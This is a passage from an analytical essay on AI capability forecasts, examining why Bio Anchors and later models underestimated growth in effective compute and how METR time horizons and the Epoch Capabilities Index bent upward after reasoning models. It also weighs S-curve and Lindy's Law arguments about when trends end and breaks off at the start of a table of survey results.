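One revision can't show whether the superforecasters repeatedly revise in the same direction. Still, their revised forecast almost exactly matched the experts' initial forecast from nine months earlier. If they are following the experts with a delay, their next revision should also be upward, which a third round of answers could check. The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon, and probably for ForecastBench, were also too low. But these misses partly reflect the same fast improvement in models over a few months, and the institute picked them as highlights from a much longer list of questions.

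During 2025, the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI later, but in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they moved them earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August their dates became slightly earlier still. Three changes are too few for a firm conclusion, but they don't show the steady drift in one direction that neglect would produce.

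The April revision was partly a response to METR's enlarged task suite, which showed a faster trend, and to new models that had stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he required for this kind of AI from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months, regardless of any change in the trend.

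People who extrapolate can also neglect a trend by leaving old figures in their models. If they know that an input is out of date, and whether it is too high or too low, they can predict the next revision. In the August update, the group's third forecaster, Brendan, noted that some of the data series behind its model dated from December and that he now expected more spending on AI infrastructure. He treated this as one of several things the model left out when he adjusted its results by judgment.

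## Knowing that a trend exists but misjudging its rate

A forecast can include every source of growth and still be far too low if one rate is wrong. The best-documented case is Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, which gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Much of what Cotra assumed about the path of AI has held up, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that date to be about twenty years too late.

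### How the forecast worked

Cotra first asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she made six guesses using the human brain as a guide, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out. The lowest starts from the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, and has a median of about 10²⁸ operations. The highest, about 10⁴¹, counts the computation in all nervous systems over the course of evolution. She gave 65% of the weight to three of the guesses in between, which concern a neural network with the brain's processing power. She reserved 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

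She then asked when a developer could afford that much compute. She assumed that from 2025 onwards, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. She also assumed that all three trends would eventually level off. The resulting median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

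Davidson's 2023 model estimated the required compute in the same way, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains. Davidson's feedback loop between AI and AI research moved the median about ten years earlier, to 2043.

### Assumed and measured growth

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with growth rates that Epoch AI had since measured, and most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra's report. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Davidson and Cotra both expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 looks like a mistake, because the article also gives it as the measured growth of training compute alone. The forecasters' inputs imply about 2.5-fold a year.

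| Growth per year | Cotra (from 2025) | Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.9-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 10.7-fold |

Crox put the measured total slightly higher, at about 12-fold, because he took training compute to be growing four- to fivefold a year.

On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for a little over half of the gap between 2.5 and 10.7. If the forecasters had expected 3.6-fold growth, efficiency would account for about three quarters. The rest of the gap comes from compute, partly because neither forecaster allowed for training runs getting longer.

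The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cotra on compute, because her slow rates begin in 2025 and she expected spending to rise rapidly before then. She thought a training run costing at least $20 million was quite likely by the end of 2020, and $1 billion by 2025, which means growth of well over twofold a year. Her spending forecast was therefore much more accurate than the table suggests for the years that Epoch AI could measure, but no similar allowance applies to her efficiency forecast.

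### What the gap does to a date

Over five years, 2.5-fold annual growth multiplies effective compute by about 98, and 10.7-fold growth multiplies it by about 140,000. At the slower rate, a 140,000-fold increase would take almost thirteen years.

A simplified version of Cotra's calculation shows the effect on a date. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020. Her most heavily weighted guess centred on 3 × 10³⁴, so effective compute had to grow by a factor of about 3 × 10¹¹. If it grows by a constant factor *r* each year, the wait in years is:

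log(3 × 10¹¹) / log *r*

| Rates used | Growth per year | Wait from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as assumed | 2.5-fold | 29 years | 2049 |
| Efficiency corrected | 5.7-fold | 15 years | 2035 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 11 years | 2031 |

This leaves out the early rise in spending, the eventual levelling off and the other five guesses, but the first date is still close to Cotra's median. Correcting the efficiency guess alone removes most of the delay.

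Crox reran Davidson's full model, and the measured growth rates had a smaller effect there. They moved the date for AI that can do all economically valuable work from his baseline of 2040 to late 2034. The effect was probably smaller because Davidson's model already has investment and research speeding up as AI becomes useful, and because Crox entered the new rates cautiously.

His second change was to estimate that AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This cut the effective compute needed for full automation by a factor of 5,000, and on its own it moved the date to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028, and the average over his optimistic and pessimistic scenarios was 2030. Only about half of the shift came from the corrected growth rates, and the rest came from a debatable judgment about what AI could already do.

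*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* goes further and argues that estimating the required compute was the hard part of the forecast, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can settle this until transformative AI arrives and its actual compute requirement is known. The report's growth rates are a firmer test of it than its 2050 date, because events have already contradicted the growth rates, while the date could still prove right. The expert panel discussed earlier also gives 2050 for its own milestone.

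### Why the efficiency rate was too low

Cotra relied mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, of image-recognition programs. They measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, a leading program from 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Efficiency therefore grew 1.7-fold a year, an estimate based on six programs.

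Cotra, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, then lowered the rate for two reasons. Researchers could work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, but nobody could do that for a transformative model, since none existed. Such a model might also require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on efficiency than on any other main part of her forecasting model, and that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment. She also warned readers that many of the inputs were not firmly established.

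Cotra's adjustment caused less of the error than the study's rate did. The study's rate was 0.75 doublings a year, Cotra's was about 0.4 and the measured rate was about 1.6. Her reduction therefore explains about 30% of the error. A forecaster who used the study's rate unchanged would still have made the other 70%.

One problem with the study is that Hernandez and Brown fixed performance at the 2012 level, so they measured progress on a task that had become easy, where researchers had already found the simplest savings. Later research found that efficiency can improve ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Even for image recognition, 1.7-fold a year was probably too low. Erdil and Besiroglu re-examined the rate in 2022 and estimated 2.5-fold a year, with an 80% interval from about 1.8 to 6. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses their work as its starting point.

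The original study also contained signs of faster progress. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had found shorter doubling times for some systems built on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in that update, mostly because she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI, having decided that AI which automates AI research would be enough. A faster efficiency rate wasn't among her main reasons, so her forecast could improve without a correction to the rate.

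Cotra's model also used single values rather than ranges for efficiency and the price of computation. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research said this made the model overconfident. It gave only about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030. A wide range for efficiency would have given early dates more weight and made it obvious how much the forecast depended on an input Cotra had hardly studied.

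### The rate is still in dispute

The threefold rate that showed Cotra's error is itself uncertain. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others, and more recent estimates are higher.

| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | Compute for the first stage of training language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given capability score, among leading models | 6-fold |
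| Scher, 2025 | Least training compute with which any model reaches a given score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. It therefore misses some recent gains from later stages, such as training a model to reason step by step. Its statistical model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In a 2026 review of the evidence, Epoch AI calls this assumption clearly false and cites Parker Whitfill's argument that it could bias the result greatly in either direction.

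*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other figures close to threefold, but they support that estimate less than they seem to. One is a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The other comes from the falling price of using AI models, with the effect of cheaper hardware subtracted, so it concerns running models rather than training them.

The sixfold estimate depends heavily on how much capability rises with compute, the quantity *k* in the equation given earlier. Ho and colleagues had only twelve Llama models from which to estimate it. If Δ*b* is the yearly rise in the quality of methods, the yearly gain in efficiency is:

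e^(Δ*b*/*k*)

Halving *k* squares the gain, so a sixfold gain becomes 36-fold. This is why the estimates from the three Llama families differed so much. The first two implied gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1, with a much lower *k*, implied twentyfold. The researchers were suspicious of the twentyfold estimate but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated the rate without using the equation. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

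Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance can fall. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold in a year.

Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because developers can train a small model on the answers of an existing strong one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the language model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. Measures like Scher's count the small model's compute but not the large one's. They show how soon other developers can match a leading model, but a company trying to build the first model at a new level has no stronger model to copy.

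The method is also sensitive to individual models. Scher's rates for single score levels ranged from about twofold a year to 30,000-fold. A commenter suspected that two inefficient early models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the results. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold, so the commenter withdrew the claim. Other objections still apply, since newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and training compute leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer. Scher's overall estimate for catching up was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

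Epoch AI's review puts efficiency growth for training as a whole at about tenfold a year, a guess with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. If that is right, effective compute grows about 36-fold a year, far more than the "measured" 10.7-fold. If two forecasters agree about compute but one assumes that efficiency grows threefold a year and the other tenfold, their forecasts of effective compute will differ by a factor of about 400 after five years.

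This disagreement matters less to someone who extrapolates capability scores directly. In the equation, a higher estimate of efficiency goes with a lower *k*, so both versions can fit the same past scores, but their forecasts differ if compute stops growing at its usual pace. On the scale of their original paper, Ho and colleagues found that leading models gained 0.55 points a year. With training compute held constant, better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year, though the estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5. Without more compute, progress could therefore continue at anywhere from less than a fifth to about nine tenths of its present pace.

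Even that calculation may be too optimistic, because some improvements in method bring large gains only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper, compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient for a small training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient for a run thirty times larger. If the pattern held up to 10²³ operations, the transformer would be over 20,000 times as efficient, though this goes about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

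According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, if the pattern holds, researchers who see efficiency rising year after year may credit a steady flow of inventions, when the cause is mostly a few old inventions becoming more effective as training runs grow. Efficiency gains would then come partly from growing compute, so a forecaster who assumed slower compute growth without also lowering the forecast for efficiency would expect too much progress.

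### Whether such errors cancel out

Mistakes about rates can make forecasts too high as well as too low. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months, or growing about tenfold a year. Later analysis with more data suggested a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year. Extending OpenAI's rate for five years would have overpredicted compute by a factor of about 100. Epoch AI reports evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it.

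Cotra's smaller errors, however, pushed the date in the same direction as the large one. Participants in the 2022 tournament described earlier were even more cautious. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) put their forecasts into Cotra's model. The median superforecaster expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years, and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. These inputs moved the model's median from 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters also expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but a real run had already cost more than that by mid-2023.

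They were less cautious than Cotra about efficiency, which they expected to double every 1.6 years. But that question was only about image recognition, so they had no reason to lower their estimate for harder tasks, as she did. Together, their rates imply that effective compute would only about double each year. The questions didn't match Cotra's inputs exactly, and the one about prices left out some savings specific to AI, so caution doesn't explain all of the difference.

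Errors cancel when they have separate causes. If twenty people estimate a growth rate and each misreads the data in a different way, their average will probably be close to the truth. But if each of them also subtracts half a doubling a year to be safe, the average will be too low by half a doubling a year, no matter how many people are added, and a five-year forecast will be too low by a factor of almost six.

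Davidson lowered his estimated rate of efficiency progress for much the same reason as Cotra had, that progress on measurable tasks might overstate progress in general. His model also borrowed from hers, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

Cautious estimates can also compound within a single forecast. If a forecaster underestimates the growth from spending, chip prices, efficiency and longer training runs by a quarter of a doubling a year each, every choice looks modest. Together they remove one doubling a year, which makes the forecast 32 times too low after five years. A similar danger arises when a forecaster checks the final date against what colleagues would find reasonable and then adjusts the least certain inputs. Cotra had little room to adjust efficiency this way, because the only other systematic study she knew of gave similar or slower rates.

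Forecasters can be right to lower a measured rate. If developers tune models to benchmarks, measured efficiency overstates progress on useful work, and Epoch AI's review makes a small allowance for this. But the size of the allowance also needs evidence. By Hadshar's reconstruction, Cotra lengthened the halving time by a factor of about 1.7, and nothing in her sources showed that this was the right amount.

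A shared habit could now make forecasts too high instead of too low. If forecasters all took Scher's 60-fold rate for catching up and applied it to progress at the frontier, they would all overpredict, and averaging their forecasts wouldn't correct the error. Listing each assumed rate beside the measured one would reveal either habit, because nearly all the assumed rates would be off in the same direction.

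## When the rate of progress itself changes

A forecaster can include every source of growth, measure each one's rate correctly and still be far off if those rates later change. Capability scores began rising at a different rate around 2024, when developers started releasing reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps to work through a problem before it answers. Developers train it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a program rewards the attempts that reach a correct result. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

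Trends in inputs gave little warning of the change, since training compute kept growing at about its old rate. Forecasters knew that models could write out their reasoning, as Google's Minerva had done in 2022, but no trend line showed what large-scale training on this technique would achieve.

### Testing for acceleration

A curve with more adjustable parts nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so a good fit is weak evidence that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore judges curves by how well they predict later results. The researchers fitted each curve to the results available at an early date and measured its error in predicting later ones, then added one more result and repeated the process. They decided in advance to rank the curves by their average error over the following six months.

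They did this for four measures of capability:

| Measure | First fit uses data up to | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | January 2024 | Yes |
| An index of mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Yes |
| An index built from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems | January 2025 | No |

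Three of the eight candidate curves were made of straight lines: a single line, which means a constant rate of progress; two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others; and a line that could bend once. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

On the first three measures combined, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best.

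The result held when the researchers prepared the data in other ways, such as counting only the main numbered releases of three companies. One version filled in the days between releases, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. It is less certain which accelerating curve fits best, because on any single measure several did nearly as well as the two lines. These curves lead to different forecasts. The separate line for reasoning models implies steady progress at the new pace, whereas a hyperbola implies that progress will keep speeding up.

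WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Also, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change in the trend. The three measures that showed faster progress rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

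The date of the break is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, with scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the record ECI scores. The best fit put the bend in April 2024, with scores rising about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before o1-preview came out. This may be because the method required the two parts of the line to meet, so the steeper part had to start early to reach the high scores of the first reasoning models. A similar fit to METR's time horizons put the bend in October 2024, with a speed-up of only 40%.

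### What the old trend would have predicted

The ECI's rise of 14 points a year covers only reasoning models. Among non-reasoning models, Epoch AI estimates that record scores rose by about 6 points a year. Suppose that someone in April 2024 had extended the slower rate for two years. The record was then 127.6, held by a version of GPT-4 Turbo:

127.6 + 2 × 6 = 139.6

The actual record in April 2026 was 161.7, held by GPT-5.5 Pro, so the forecast would have been 22 points too low. At 6 points a year, the index would not have reached 161.7 until the end of 2029. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 5 points, so the miss equals more than four doublings.

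By the fitted lines, about 12 of the 22 points come from the steeper slope after September 2024 and about 5 from the one-off jump. Most of the rest comes from GPT-4 Turbo being below its trend line and GPT-5.5 Pro being above its own.

Nobody could have made this exact forecast in April 2024, because Epoch AI fitted the 6-point slope with hindsight. Seven of the ten models used in the fit came out after that version of GPT-4 Turbo, and nobody was yet sorting models into reasoning and non-reasoning. The index didn't exist yet either. If it had, a forecaster looking only at the record scores since GPT-4 in March 2023 would have seen a rise of 1.4 points in 13 months and predicted about 130. One who used the 8 points a year from the longer analysis would have predicted about 144. Both forecasts are far too low, even though they include the growth visible in their data.

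A break also takes time to detect. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model had beaten it by 13 August, although the trend line had risen to 164.5. The record was still inside the 90% range for the next record, so the gap wasn't clear evidence of a slowdown. By late October the record was 166, about a point below the line. If growth halved to 7 points a year, the record would take roughly six months to fall out of the range, and everyone who extended the old line during those months would make the same mistake.

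### METR's doubling time

When Kwa and colleagues reported the seven-month doubling time in March 2025, they noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR now has more data, but the size of the speed-up depends on the tasks and on the first year included. These are the doubling times that METR published in January 2026:

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged suite of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
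| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The usual summary that horizons now double about every four months corresponds to the 131-day figure. The enlarged suite gives a steeper line because it lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The two figures for 2019 onwards match partly because METR didn't retest the oldest models and used their original results in both.

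A doubling time of 196 days means 3.6-fold growth a year, and 89 days means about 17-fold. After two years, forecasts using these rates differ by a factor of about 23. Estimates from short windows reflect a real change sooner, but they use fewer models, so one unusual release can change them substantially. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025 so far. Both are longer than the 109 days METR calculated on the original tasks for models since 2024, which included models released later in 2025.

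### The 24-hour forecast

Cotra had to choose between these rates on 14 January 2026, when she forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, somewhat above the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. Extending from there at the faster rate, a doubling every 131 days, would have given about 42 hours, just above her 80th percentile of 40 hours. Her forecast therefore took the trend into account but gave the faster rate little weight.

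Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 14.5 hours (akimakimov, 2026, *AGI Progress Journal*). METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting on 3 March, and two days later Cotra put the time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

That interval is too wide to show a further acceleration. In the ten weeks between the two Claude models, the horizon would have grown from five hours to about seven and a half at the 131-day rate, and to six and a half at the old rate. Both values are inside the interval. The estimate was imprecise because few of METR's tasks were hard enough. Of the 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

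Cotra nevertheless concluded that her forecast was much too low. She also pointed to projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a compiler from precise specifications. AI agents had done these imperfectly, but better than most people expected. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured. Starting from 12 hours in February, the horizon would reach about 70 hours by then with the 131-day doubling time and about 155 with the 89-day one, so her new guess implies a pace between the two.

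She also suggested in her post on Planned Obsolescence that horizons might soon grow faster for a reason that has little to do with better models. People routinely divide a month-long project among several workers, which is hard to do with a one-hour debugging job. If a year-long project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any length. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a large project well is itself a long task.

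METR's measurements on the January suite don't show that any model has passed 24 hours. The 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, the last model METR measured on that suite, suggests a 50% horizon of roughly 12 to 19 hours, and METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable. The forecast still looks likely to be too low. Starting from 12 hours in February, the horizon would reach 24 hours in June at the faster rate or August at the old one. If the true February figure was only 5.3 hours, it would reach 24 hours in November at the faster rate, but not until 2027 at the old one. METR's November revision, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses different tasks, so a horizon measured on them would test the forecast only approximately.

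### The case for an S-curve

Growth could also slow down. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint from the University of Pennsylvania, argue that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. They fitted this curve to the horizons of 15 leading models:

*h* = γ × σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, *d* is the release date, σ is the same S-shaped function as before, and γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where the horizon is half its ceiling. In the best fit, that point falls on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint.

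The fit depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured errors. They minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its line to the horizon's logarithm. By their measure, predicting five minutes for GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds, counts as no larger an error than predicting 115 minutes for a model with a horizon of 110. The few most recent models therefore largely determine the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their comparison with METR's exponential curve inexact.

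The curve also levels off at only a little over three hours. METR originally estimated about 90 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 for Grok 4 in July, so the curve must pass through roughly 100 minutes in early June and level off at about twice that. METR had already published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models in the fit, in December 2025. That estimate was almost five hours, though with a wide interval, and the later one for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

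The growth rate gives another way to check. On an S-curve, the proportional growth rate is:

growth rate of *h* = δ₁ × (1 − σ)

At the inflection point σ is one half, so growth has already slowed to half its initial rate. If the inflection had come in June 2025, the doubling time should have been lengthening for some time by then, but METR's estimates of it got shorter.

The preprint's second model is harder to dismiss. It calculates an AI system's horizon by multiplying two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the reasoning added to it. As one levels off, the other can keep the horizon growing, so a series of breakthroughs can look like a single exponential trend. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows more and more slowly as each technology matures, then stops growing after the last one. Their fit puts the inflection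 point for language models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line assumes that developers will keep finding new technologies in time to sustain the trend.

They present the model as a plausible alternative and say that continued exponential growth is plausible too. It has more adjustable parts than METR's line and only 15 data points. It also has a problem that affects any attempt to predict a plateau early. Well before the inflection point, σ(*x*) is almost equal to e^*x*, so the curve is approximately:

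*h* ≈ γ × e^δ₂ × e^(δ₁*d*)

The data then determine only the product γ × e^δ₂. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point later leaves the curve so far almost unchanged. METR cites this as a reason not to fit S-curves, since tiny differences in early data can produce very different fitted ceilings.

### How long trends last

Some commentators treated the preprint as an example of people refusing to believe in exponential growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) says that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic effectively debunked it on the day it appeared. That was premature, because METR didn't publish horizons for those models until 20 February. Those horizons count strongly against the simple S-curve, but not against the general idea that growth will slow when the current technology matures.

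In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential trend ends, but points out that forecasters often announce the end too early. Official forecasters, for example, repeatedly predicted that growth in new solar installations would level off, but it continued. Someone who understands what drives a trend may be able to predict when it will end. For someone who doesn't, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, so the rule gives a median estimate of seven more years.

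The rule also gives probabilities. If a trend has lasted *t* years, the chance that it ends within the next *s* years is:

*s* / (*t* + *s*)

With *t* = 7 and *s* = 2, this is 2/9, or the 22% chance that Alexander gives of the trend ending within two years. The result depends on which trend is meant. AI has been improving quickly since 2019, but the present rate dates only from about September 2024. Counting from then to December 2026 gives a *t* of about 2.2 and a 48% chance of a change within two years. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, which favours the shorter age for a forecaster who is extending the recent rate. The rule doesn't predict whether the next change will be a slowdown or another acceleration.

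He also says that anyone who expects a plateau should explain what will cause it. Slower growth in compute is one such explanation, and it comes with a rough date. His example of aircraft speed records shows how a trend can continue through a series of technologies and then stop. Propellers gave way to jets and finally ramjets, and the record has stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody has had enough reason to pay for something faster.

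### A temporary boost from reinforcement learning

Another reason to expect a slowdown is that the speed-up may have come from an increase in reinforcement learning that developers can't repeat. When they first trained reasoning models, reinforcement learning used little compute compared with pre-training, so they could expand it many times over without adding much to the total compute.

Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute on pre-training and 1 on reinforcement learning. Raising reinforcement learning to 10 units increases the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase, to 100, adds 82%, and another, to 1,000, makes the total five and a half times as large. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the company's total training compute. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used about a tenth as much compute as pre-training for o3, and between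 a tenth and an equal amount for Grok 4, which came out three months later. If those estimates are right, the increases that added little to total compute were nearly over by mid-2025.

After a slowdown of this kind, models would keep the gains they had made but improve at the old rate again. If the doubling time goes back from four months to seven at the start of 2027, a forecast for the end of 2028 that assumes four months will be about six times too high.

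So far there is no clear sign of this. The ECI was still close to its 14-point line in October 2026, and Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found continued exponential improvement in some capabilities. That doesn't rule the argument out, since the gains may lag behind the spending and developers may have found other easy improvements in the meantime. In late 2024, models also began to use more compute when answering and more reinforcement learning in training at the same time, and the trend lines can't separate the two effects.

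AI systems that do AI research could instead speed progress up again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much this is already happening, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Whether the break is an artefact

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, questions whether progress sped up at all. He argues that the ECI and METR's time horizon could both show a bend in 2024 because of how people built the tests. If so, the two measures don't confirm each other.

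He argues that some tests separate weaker models from stronger ones more sharply than others. Suppose a model's chance of getting a single step right rises from 90% to 95%. Its score rises by five points on one-step tasks, but from 12% to 36% on tasks that need 20 correct steps in a row. Steady progress will therefore look faster when testers move from short tasks to long ones, unless the statistical model fully corrects for the difference.

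Lewis thinks that both measures made such a move at about the right time. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, and he finds that their slopes in the ECI average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend in its raw scores bends at about 25%, where the short tasks run out. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it is a single benchmark with a fairly gentle slope, so its result fits Lewis's explanation as well as Epoch AI's. He calls his evidence far from conclusive.

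The spacing of METR's scale counts somewhat against him, because Fithian found the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours much harder for AI than the step from 5 minutes to 30. On METR's original estimates, the time horizons of leading models rose from 5 minutes to 30 between March 2023 and October 2024, doubling about every eight months. They then rose to almost five hours by November 2025, doubling about every four months. Progress was faster on the harder step, so correcting for difficulty would make the acceleration larger. However, the five-hour estimate is very uncertain, and at the low end of its interval most of the difference in doubling times disappears.

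Other known measurement problems look too small to have caused the break on their own. A technical note by METR (2026) estimates that uncertainty in task lengths may have inflated the best models' 50% horizons, and that correcting for it would lower them by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Suppose horizons appear to double six times in two years and only the final figure is inflated. Cutting that figure by 30% changes the doubling time from 4 months to 4.4, and cutting it by 60% changes it to 5.1, which is still shorter than seven months. ErnestScribbler raises another possible bias, which can't be tested with METR's public data. If the people who timed the harder tasks were also more skilled, those tasks look shorter than they should, and horizons are growing faster than METR estimates.

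The size of the break is therefore less certain than its existence. Lewis's objection matters less for forecasting the published scores than for forecasting what AI can do, because a bend caused by the tests still makes earlier forecasts of those scores wrong.

### Many misses from one break

A forecaster who in 2023 extended the trends in the ECI, the time horizon and ten mathematics benchmarks to 2026 would probably have been too low on nearly all of them. Reasoning models could have caused every one of these misses, so together they are weaker evidence that she is biased than the same number of independent misses would be.

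Repeated misses on the low side are much weaker evidence of bias if they share a single cause. Suppose a biased forecaster is too low 80% of the time and an unbiased one 50% of the time. Each independent low miss multiplies the odds of bias by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so twelve multiply them by 1.6¹², or about 280. If a single change in the rate of progress determined all twelve results, together they multiply the odds by only 1.6.

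Real errors usually fall between these extremes. If every pair of *n* errors has the same correlation ρ, averaging them gives as much information as this number of independent errors:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Twelve errors with a correlation of 0.8 between them are equivalent to about 1.2 independent errors. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, because at that correlation the number can never exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25. Forecasts from other periods would help more, since different events would affect them.

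A break in the trend excuses a wrong forecast only if the forecast was made before the data showed the break. The expert panel made its low forecast for the time horizon in spring 2026, after the data showed the break, so that forecast isn't excused unless the members had grounds for expecting a slowdown. Forecasts from 2025 are harder to judge, because reasoning models were already public but there were few results to measure the new rate from.

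The 2024 break shows that trends can accelerate, and the compute trend that OpenAI published in 2018 shows that they can slow down. Two cases are too few to estimate how often either happens, but they are a reason for wider ranges. A forecaster who extends a four-month doubling time for two years predicts six doublings. If the growth rate doubles at the start, her forecast is six doublings too low, and if it halves, her forecast is three too high. If she gives each outcome a 10% chance, she should expect her forecast to be 0.3 doublings too low on average. Correcting for that would raise it by about 23%, whereas the two outcomes are 64 times the trend and one-eighth of it.

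## Outcomes that the published trends do not capture

Respondents to AI Digest's survey generally came close when forecasting benchmark scores for 2025. They did worse on questions about money, danger and public opinion, and knowing the benchmark scores in advance would hardly have helped them.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
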